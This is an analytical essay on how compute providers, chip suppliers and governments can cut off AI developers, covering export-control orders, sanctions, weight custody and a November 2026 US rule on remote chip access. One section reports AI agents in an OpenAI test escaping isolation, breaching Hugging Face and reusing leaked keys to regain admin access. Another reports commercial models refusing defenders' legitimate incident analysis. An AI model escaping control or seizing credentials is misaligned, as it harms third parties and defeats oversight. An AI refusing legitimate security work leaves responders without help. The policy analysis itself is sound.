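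In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of its most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running. It could do this because it controls which model answers each request. By contrast, a provider that only rented machines to Anthropic would have had trouble telling Fable 5 from the older Claude Opus 4.8, and might have had to shut down both.

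Even Anthropic couldn't apply the order only to the people it named because, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, the company couldn't separate users by nationality in real time. American users lost access too.

A hyperscaler that hosts a finished model and sells access to it can remove that model without affecting the rest of its service. A suspended model can also still reach users through such hosts. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies using the models, recommended checking whether any managed service or secondary platform was still sending requests to the models.

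### How a provider learns of a breach

Microsoft acted against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported on 6 August 2025 that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Lawfare, the arrangement began in 2022. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would conduct a formal review, with technical help from a consulting firm.

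Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had used the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They did not open the unit's files. The company's records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including that the unit used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft then disabled specified subscriptions and left its other work for Israel in place. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

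Microsoft's business records were therefore enough to support a cut-off once someone had told it where to look, but the company had not acted on them in the preceding three years. A regulator or whistleblower might likewise have to tell a provider that an AI developer had skipped a required safety test.

The action came too late to keep the data in place. Sources told the Guardian that the unit had as much as 8,000 terabytes of calls in the Dutch data centre. CBS News reports that they also said the data seemed to have left the country within days of the August report. According to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

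That is 8,000 times the size of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example, so a customer that learned of an investigation could easily move its weights elsewhere before the review ended. Asking the customer for an explanation would itself reveal the investigation. A provider that considered the risk serious could first block large outgoing transfers and let the customer's service continue while it investigated. This would help only if the customer had no copies of the weights elsewhere.

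### Who decides, and how quickly

Microsoft enforced its own terms against the Israeli unit, but it relied on public law when it cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union imposed sanctions covering Nayara on 18 July 2025, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Rediff (2025) dates Microsoft's suspension to 28 July, ten days later. In the Israeli case, Microsoft acted 50 days after the Guardian's report. A provider can act faster on a sanctions list because it only has to match a name, whereas a suspected breach of its terms requires an investigation.

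A direct government order can be even faster. Anthropic received the letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and announced the same day that it was shutting off both models. The government had gathered its evidence beforehand. eWeek, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's providers, had alerted US officials.

Some grounds for a cut-off are much vaguer. After SpaceX leased its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic in May 2026, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm. The press release did not include the condition, and Fortune (2026) found its status unclear.

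SpaceX may not need such a clause. Musk said the lease has a basic term of 180 days, after which it can be cancelled on 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. A provider that competes with its customer could therefore take back the machines for ordinary commercial reasons. A developer that feared this might be slower to tell its provider about a safety problem.

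### Stored weights and dependent users

Suspending an account can also lock a customer out of its own files. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its data even though it had fully paid for its licences (Thyagarajan, 2025, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). An AI developer could lose access to the only complete copy of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

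The provider can return the weights, delete them or hold them. If it returns them, the developer can resume elsewhere. If it deletes them and the accusation proves false, nobody can repair the damage. Holding them until someone has reviewed the decision to cut off access avoids both problems. A provider can hold the weights even when they are encrypted and it has no key, because it only has to prevent copying and deletion.

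In July 2026, OpenAI moved the saved versions of its own research model to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. OpenAI controlled both the files and the keys, but an outside compute provider might not.

A cut-off also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic said it had deployed a commercial model to hundreds of millions of people and was withdrawing it over a narrow flaw. Customers could switch to its other models, but Greenberg Traurig warned that a replacement might need checks against company policies and industry rules. A provider could reduce the harm by letting existing services run for a few days while blocking new training. That delay would be hard to justify if the model was helping someone carry out an attack.

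The known effects of Microsoft cutting off Nayara were limited to email, Teams and other office and cloud services. Nayara, which owns about 8% of India's refining capacity according to S&P Global, also cut production. Hydrocarbon Processing attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions.

### Appeals and mistakes

Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for temporary relief under India's arbitration law. It argued that neither Indian law nor its contract allowed Microsoft to suspend service because of European sanctions. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored service on 30 July, before the hearing. The court then let Nayara withdraw its petition, with permission to return if the problem recurred.

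Because Microsoft reversed its decision quickly, the court never ruled on whether it had been entitled to act. Microsoft was also in discussions about the case in Europe, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason it changed its mind. An AI developer in one country that rents from a provider in another could face the same conflict between laws.

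The government's letter gave Anthropic no detailed reasons to dispute. The company said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It obeyed the order while disputing it. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that access returned on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

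Rozenshtein, a law professor, criticised the letter for lacking standards and relying on disputed technical facts. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after a third-party assessment, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Their dispute with the government was therefore largely about procedure.

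Under a workable procedure, a compute provider cutting off a customer would probably give written reasons and the measurements behind them, preserve the customer's files, and let an independent reviewer see the customer's code if necessary. The reviewer would have to work quickly, because a three-week delay like Anthropic's would use nearly a quarter of a 90-day training run, whereas a three-day delay would use about 3%.

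### AI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model by running them as agents, programs in which a model takes actions by itself. Some of these agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff traced the activity to the agents, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal software server, the company took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

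The technical means to stop the agents were available throughout, but the people responsible for incident response did not use them because they had not recognised how serious the agents' cooperation was. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that OpenAI took about a week to notice the escape. OpenAI's later report implies 11 days, from the first internet access on 8 July to an alert on 19 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents were using, so it could not have asked a particular compute provider to stop them. Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

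OpenAI then shut the model down in stages:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI stopped the hacking test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and blocked outgoing network traffic |
| 23 July | It reported that all work using the model's family had stopped and that the weights were locked |
| 25 July | It stopped all training and inference with the research model and models derived from it |
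| 29 July | It found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic |

If a developer with full access to its own systems missed one version for six days, an outside provider would probably miss more. Revoking credentials mattered as much as shutting down machines. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping one model would not have prevented this unless OpenAI had also invalidated every credential its agents had obtained.

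Compute providers had a small part in the response. The agents used an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal said its platform and the separation between customers remained intact, and advised customers to require authentication and restrict outgoing connections. It did not report suspending any account. Suspending an account would have closed one of the agents' routes, but the models were running in OpenAI's own research environment and could have looked for another.

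A model that had copied its weights to rented servers would be harder to cut off. To stop a worm-like AI system, an example Heim and colleagues give, every provider with a copy would have to find it and shut it down. Any copy they missed could keep running and perhaps spread again.

Automatic refusals can also obstruct defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines. Companies that enforce safety rules automatically therefore need a quick way to make exceptions for people responding to an emergency.

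### What a customer can still do afterwards

A cut-off stops work on one provider's machines. How much that hinders the customer depends on how much computing it needs to continue.

Large training runs are the easiest to obstruct. Suppose a provider stops a 90-day run on 38,000 H100s after 60 days. A developer with a recent copy of the weights stored elsewhere loses little work, but needs another 38,000 H100s to finish the run in 30 days. If it can find only 3,800, the rest will take 300 days. A developer with no outside copy has to start again. A cut-off would hinder a company like Anthropic much less, because it already has several large providers and could move the run to one of them, perhaps by delaying other work.

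Cutting off compute affects a public service sooner, because users notice as soon as the machines stop. Colossus 1 contains more than 220,000 GPUs, and Anthropic uses it for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Its capacity is about a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Losing it could force the company to limit customers' use or raise prices. But Anthropic's other providers would still hold the models, so the service could continue on a smaller scale.

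Small-scale misuse is very hard to prevent by cutting off access to compute. A one-terabyte model barely fits in the memory of 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. If the user stores each weight in four bits, seven chips are enough, so a standard eight-chip server can run it. At $3 per chip-hour, that server would cost about $17,000 a month to rent. A criminal group with stolen weights could move to a new provider each time one closed its account, or buy a server and avoid providers.

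A single server could run a dangerous model for a few people long after a large public service had shut down. A cut-off can delay the creation of a dangerous model and limit how many people use it, but it cannot recall the weights once copies have spread. Timing is important because no finished copy exists for anyone to run elsewhere until training ends.

### Who can order a halt

Governments have stronger powers over foreign customers than over domestic ones. Once the US Treasury blocks a foreign company under sanctions law, American firms generally may not do business with it, so every American compute provider has to stop serving it. The Commerce Department's unfinished cloud rule would also have let the department restrict some foreign accounts.

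The June order relied on export controls, and Greenberg Traurig calls it their first known use against a particular frontier model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government published neither the letter nor its legal basis, which Just Security considers most likely to be the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about sales to China.

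It is less clear whether the law covers the use of an AI model. An essay for the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter required a licence for the models themselves, not for answers that might reveal controlled technology. Users of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. The essay adds that the department has said potential access to technology alone does not count as its release. Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to settle the question.

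Since August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that a developer fix a violation, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power applies to the developer and concerns the model's availability on the European market, so the Commission cannot use it to order a data centre to switch off a training run.

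| Power | Who has to act | Could it halt a domestic training run? |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | Every American provider | Not normally, because they mainly concern foreign companies and people |
| Proposed US cloud rule | American cloud providers | No; it concerns foreign accounts and is not in force |
| US export-control letter | The company that receives it | Perhaps indirectly, by barring foreign employees from the model |
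| Article 93 of the EU AI Act | The model's developer | No; it concerns market access |

The June export-control order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Such an order could indirectly force a laboratory to pause its work if it had to exclude many of its engineers. But the laboratory could also continue with American employees on American machines, so the order is a poor substitute for a power to stop dangerous training.

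European data-protection authorities can ban a company from processing personal data, which could interrupt a training run that used such data. But the ban would be on privacy grounds, and the developer might resume after removing the data. Neither these powers nor California's and New York's AI laws expressly let officials order a compute provider to halt a domestic training run because the model is dangerous. A US president might try to use a broader emergency or defence law, but it is uncertain whether the courts would accept that.

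A government facing an urgent risk would therefore probably have to ask the provider to act under its own contract, and the provider's business interests could influence its decision.

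## US export rules on rented compute, and the part of chip suppliers

Export law gives the US government more power over data centres abroad than it has over AI training at home. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule under which a foreign data centre may need an American licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Compute providers and chip suppliers now have to find out who uses the chips and refuse unlicensed business, which makes the rule the largest legal test so far of using them as enforcers.

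Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the bureau's stated aim for the rule, which is to stop "certain foreign actors" from using computing power based on US technology to threaten American security and foreign policy. A model's safety does not affect whether the rule applies. But a safety law that relied on compute providers would need much the same records, identity checks and refusals, so the rule will show whether providers can handle them on a large scale.

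The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for what most people call artificial intelligence, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). An "SI model" here is any AI model, however modest.

### Buying chips and renting them

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. On 17 November 2023 it began to require a licence for exports to Chinese companies' operations in other countries too (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026), so a Beijing company's subsidiary in Malaysia could not buy an H100 without one. The requirement also covers companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of 22 countries under US arms embargoes that includes Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed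 on 31 May 2026 that the requirement was still in force (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced AI chip could apparently rent one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that a company selling computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says smugglers probably took some of these chips to China, but that renting looked like a legal way to get the same computing power.

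The bureau now denies that renting was always legal. The 2023 requirement covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and the bureau says this has always included chips in other countries if a Chinese company is the data centre's main remote user, with more than half of the centre's compute. It says companies that broke the requirement should report themselves, so a company that relied on the earlier advice may have to decide whether to report sales it thought were lawful.

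### How the rule binds suppliers and data centres

An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. This one applied from the day of publication, with comments open until 19 January 2027. (Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* said it would start after 90 days, but that period applies only to data centres that already had Chinese customers.)

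The main provision covers advanced chips, servers containing them, and related software and technology. An exporter needs a licence to send these to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips involved.

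A supplier selling to a foreign data centre now has to take several steps:

1. It asks how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and obtains enough information to show the bureau.
2. It works out whether the access that covered companies have, or will have, exceeds the limit.
3. It resolves any warning signs before it ships anything. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use.
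4. If it knows that the limit will be exceeded, it applies for a licence, and the bureau considers each application individually.
5. If no licence is needed, it tells the buyer that a later change to a restricted use will require one.

Before the third step, a supplier could benefit from a customer that told it little, even though "knowledge" in export law already included awareness that something was highly probable. Under the new rule, the supplier has to get an answer or risk liability.

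The rule also binds data centres that bought their chips long ago. US export law regulates transfers within a foreign country, and the bureau counts a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer even if the chips never move. For example, a Japanese operator that lawfully bought 10,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers would need an American licence to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company in 2027. According to WilmerHale, the duty falls on whoever possesses the chips, even if another company imported them. The rule covers foreign data centres run by American companies, as well as American chips built into foreign-made servers.

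The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent the same 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule. The Commerce Department has proposed, but not finalised, a separate rule that would require the American cloud provider to verify the company's identity, but not to refuse it for being Chinese.

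A foreign data centre that already provided "a significant volume" of computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule does not define "significant", although the bureau seems to have the 12 million limit in mind. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that applying by the deadline is not enough. An operator could apply promptly and still miss it because officials had not decided its case.

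### Linked sites and the customer's customer

The rule adds together the chips in "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources and workloads through a physical or digital network. An operator therefore can't stay below the limit by spreading one customer over several of its buildings. For example, 400 H100s come to about 6.3 million TPP, well below the limit, but 400 at each of two linked sites come to 12.7 million.

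According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule does not settle whether an operator has to add up the compute rented by different customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at one site, each has 7.9 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. A cautious operator would apply for a licence, but a less cautious one might apply the limit to each customer separately.

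A company could also rent from several unrelated providers and stay below the limit at each. For example, 700 H100s from each of ten providers would total 7,000, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks at 34% utilisation. If the company connected the sites for a single training run, they might count as linked, but each provider would know only about its own 700 chips. The rule provides no shared record of customers that would show all ten contracts.

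The rule covers some customers who act for someone else. According to its preamble, a licence may be needed when a data centre serves a company from an unrestricted country, if that company trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or provides models to it. Read literally, this could cover a Singaporean firm that rents machines in Japan and sells a chatbot to a Chinese retailer. It is unclear how much of the rented capacity would count, because the same machines would also serve other clients. Data centres may have to rewrite their contracts to require customers to disclose how they use the capacity and for whom.

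The Chinese tenders of 2023 and 2024 show which orders the new rule would affect. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The eight-chip server that one university rented has a TPP of about 40,000, which is 1/300 of the limit. The 4,000 A100s that an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought have a total TPP of almost 20 million, which is above the limit. If those 4,000 chips had been abroad, their operator would have needed a licence under the new rule, provided that the operator knew who the user was.

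Law firms also disagree about whom the rule covers. Most describe a test based on the location of a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies owned or controlled by people in the listed countries. A Singaporean company whose majority owner is an individual in Shanghai might be covered only under Jones Day's reading. Under either reading, a supplier has to ask about such ownership, and the rule states no minimum share for this check, whereas the earlier cloud proposal used 25%.

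### What 12 million TPP can train

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. In an 8-bit format the speed doubles and the number of bits halves, so the TPP is the same.

1. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758 H100s.
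2. At 34% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 2.55 × 10^17 FLOP/s.
3. They need about 3.9 × 10^7 seconds, or 15 months, to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.
4. They need about 12 years to perform 10^26, the American threshold.

National Law Review worked out how many of each type of chip would exceed the limit.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
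| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A rule aimed at frontier training could have set a much higher limit. Performing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 38,000 H100s, 50 times the November limit of 758. The November limit restricts Chinese companies' access to American computing power for almost any substantial purpose. It applies equally to inference, for which 758 H100s are a sizeable resource, with enough memory for more than 50 copies of the one-terabyte model in the earlier examples.

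The limit also leaves out most of what a safety regulator would want to know. The amount of computing matters only for customers whose nationality brings them under the rule. A British company could therefore rent 38,000 H100s to train a dangerous model for its own use without triggering the rule, while a Chinese hospital group that used 800 to analyse scans would trigger it.

Still, the limit caps how much computing capacity a customer can have at one time, as Seferis and Fist recommend. Their three-year limit for the American threshold, about 3,100 H100s, is four times as high as this one.

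Access below the November limit can still be useful for training. At 34% utilisation, 757 H100s could repeat the training of Covenant-72B in about three weeks. As accelerators become faster, fewer will fit under the limit unless the bureau raises it.

### The exception for recommender systems

The rule exempts computing used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products or content to users. The definition excludes any system that generates new content. Social media companies and online shops need large numbers of accelerators to run recommender systems. The supplier has to report the arrangement to the bureau.

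The exception applies only if the customer uses the chips exclusively for such a system, so the provider needs to know more about the workload than its billing records show. For example, a Chinese shopping site that rents chips to choose which products to display would be disqualified if it also used them at night to write product descriptions. Published experiments with power sensors focused on distinguishing training from other work, and they offer little evidence that a provider could tell a recommender from a text generator.

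Training is even harder to classify, because recommender systems also need training. Kimpson's approach of recording the declared work and looking for anything different might help, but a customer that constantly updates its models would trigger many alarms. The provider could ask for signed reports from the chips, but these do not yet work well across whole clusters. For now it will probably have to rely on what the customer declares and threaten to cut off service if the declaration is false.

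### Five countries and the chip factories

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The bureau considers the risk of diversion to forbidden users higher there. (Holland & Knight add the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, while other law firms list only the five.)

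Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence as long as the supplier sends monthly reports. Each report must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any further users, and give the destination, product, TPP, quantity and date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The exemption gives American hyperscalers an advantage over local competitors in these markets. The president has spoken of restricting data centres that American companies operate abroad, so the exemption may not last in its present form, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find it unclear what policy might follow.

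The bureau can add more countries. It also plans to look for governments that tolerate evasion, and could respond by restricting imports or adding organisations to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Besides renting or smuggling advanced chips, Chinese companies can design their own and have a foreign factory make them. The rule therefore requires factories to look more closely at a chip's designer. Officials presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and the rule removes some of the ways a factory could overcome that presumption. Shipping certain chips to any destination also requires a licence if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorised". This can affect companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight note that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approved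 status face immediate disruption.

### The rules it replaced and the January rule

The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Commerce Department had already announced it would not enforce. The old rule divided the world into three groups. Companies in 18 allied countries could receive unlimited chips unless their ultimate parent was in a restricted country. China and other arms-embargoed countries could expect a refusal. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the default allowance for every other country as 790 million TPP, which is about 50,000 H100s. Governments that gave satisfactory security commitments could receive up to twice as much.

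The old rule also let a customer in this third group buy chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new limit is less than half that figure, but it applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use at a data centre, regardless of who bought the chips or when they arrived.

The repeal also ended the controls on model weights and the security conditions for data centres abroad. The November rule instead depends mainly on the nationality of the users. A data centre with a large Chinese customer needs a licence even if it is well guarded. One with only Brazilian customers might not need a licence, even if its security is poor, unless it is in a country where chips need one anyway.

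A rule of January 2026 deals with chips that go to China itself. According to its summary in the Federal Register, it covers Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips. The text in the Federal Register (2026) sets several conditions for a licence:

- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive of the same product.
- Production for China may not take factory capacity away from American customers.
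- Every shipment must go through third-party testing before it leaves the United States.
- The final recipient must have rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The January rule, which came ten months earlier, also calls for lists of remote users, since controlling who buys a chip does not control who uses it. But it requires an operator in China to do the screening, and American officials would find it hard to check whether a list was complete. A Chinese company that wants American computing power may now face either rule, depending on whether the chips are in Shanghai or Kuala Lumpur.

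### Legal authority and the bills in Congress

The bureau bases the November rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it regulate goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that the law supports every part of the rule, because renting out computing power is a service. The bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use through cloud services. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law when the bureau issued the rule. A company challenging the rule could cite the bureau's support for the bill as evidence that existing law doesn't give it this power.

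The bureau replies that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls" on where chips go and how their owners use them. This argument is probably strongest for new shipments, since governments have long blocked exports for particular uses. It is weaker for a foreign operator that already owns its chips and accepts a new customer. If a court accepted this argument only for new shipments, suppliers would still have to ask about a data centre's customers before each sale, but the bureau would have much less control over chips already abroad.

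Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes the bureau's unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes similar wording as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. A later administration could change an interim rule more easily than it could change an act of Congress.

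Two other bills deal with the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act would require makers of controlled chips to include a way to verify each chip's location, and exporters to report signs of diversion. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can review arms sales. The November rule does not depend on either bill. Any of the three bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

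### Tracking chips after the sale

A chip maker or server vendor can help enforce such rules before a data centre has any customers. It knows the serial number and first buyer of each product. It can keep records of resales, ask buyers where the chips are, visit their sites, and refuse further supplies or technical support to a buyer that gives unsatisfactory answers.

Sales records are more useful if someone can compare them with records kept by others. The monthly reports on American companies in the five countries will give the bureau part of a chip registry, and its licence files will cover other buyers there. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres will also have to disclose GPU imports and power use. An inspector would have good reason to visit a site whose operator declared 10,000 H100s but which never drew more than 2 megawatts, when the chips alone could use about 7.

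Dummy servers, like those prosecutors allege were used in the case linked to the server maker Super Micro, can still fool an inspector. A chip that proves its own location would be harder to imitate. In the proposed checks, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, as in remote attestation, and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server.

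A chip that is supposed to be in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, should be able to answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. If a smuggler has moved it to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, the reply will take at least 26 milliseconds. The smuggler can add delay but cannot make the signal travel faster. Slow networks can also delay replies from chips that have not been moved, so a late reply should prompt further questions before anyone assumes a crime.

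The location check depends on keeping the chip's signing key secret, and physical attacks like TEE.fail could expose it. With a stolen key, a machine in Johor could respond to the check in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip so that it reports no location. The supplier could then withhold software updates, but that would matter little to someone willing to keep using the software already installed.

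Location checks would help mainly with smuggling. They do not detect renting, because when a company in Beijing uses a chip in Johor over the internet, the chip is where its owner says it is. Enforcing the November rule therefore requires checks on users.

### Smuggling

US prosecutors charged several senior Super Micro employees in 2026 with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). If a server with eight accelerators cost $400,000, that sum would buy about 6,000 servers, containing about 50,000 accelerators. If those were H100s working together, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than 70 days. The true number of accelerators depends on the models and prices involved and may be quite different, but even a tenth of 50,000 would be several times the new rental limit.

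The defendants worked for a supplier, so a registry maintained only by suppliers would have relied partly on the people now accused. Independent records, such as customs filings or signed replies from the chips, would reduce that dependence.

In October, a report linked 32 restricted B300 chips to China Telecom after someone left a monitoring tool open to the internet. Together, the chips come to about 1.7 million TPP, a seventh of the limit. They were found through carelessness, so the discovery is weak evidence of how many others remain hidden. Smuggling also becomes more attractive as legal renting becomes harder, so stricter rules on data centres may move some demand back to physical chips.

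### Nvidia's condition for data centres

Nvidia began restricting its customers' Chinese business before the government published its rule. Citing five people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times reported on 3 November that Nvidia had told data-centre operators to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia had been giving the instruction verbally since the summer, and it applied only to future contracts (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The number of approved Asian buyers had also fallen by more than half.

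Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. In a statement quoted in Yeni Safak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, it said US policy encouraged cloud companies to "win business everywhere they can", which is hard to reconcile with the reported condition.

The 51% figure closely matches the bureau's interpretation of the 2023 requirement, under which a Chinese company may not be the main user of a data centre's chips without a licence. Nvidia may have been trying to keep its customers on the right side of that line, though it has not explained the figure. The condition does not ensure compliance with the November limit. Two examples show the difference:

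| Data centre | Share rented to one Chinese company | Nvidia's reported condition | New 12 million TPP limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | 9,000 chips, or 45% | Met | Exceeded nearly 12 times over |
| 1,000 H100s | 700 chips, or 70% | Broken | Not exceeded |

The second data centre would stay within the new limit but could still break the 2023 requirement as the bureau reads it. (The examples treat a share of chips as a share of sales.)

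A provider that wants new chips from a supplier such as Nvidia has to accept the supplier's terms, even in a country where the US government has little influence. The supplier could use this leverage for safety, for example by selling large clusters only to providers that identify their largest customers and record what those customers use. It would have less influence over a provider that could switch to another chip maker, and none over Google's use of its own TPUs.

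A private condition also has drawbacks as a form of regulation. No official document appears to set out the 51% requirement, so a data centre can't easily show that it has complied or appeal if Nvidia refuses to supply it. Nvidia profits from each sale and competes with other chip makers, which gives it reason to make exceptions for valuable customers. A government that wanted to rely on suppliers would need written terms and a way to check that suppliers applied them.

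### Industry's objections

Data-centre operators object first to the cost. One cloud provider said of Nvidia's condition, "It will definitely hurt business." The November rule could be more expensive because operators have to measure TPP across all their customers, trace ownership and ask what those customers do for others. Existing contracts may not entitle them to this information. Providers may lose clients by asking for too much of it, but they also risk losing their supply of chips if they don't ask for enough.

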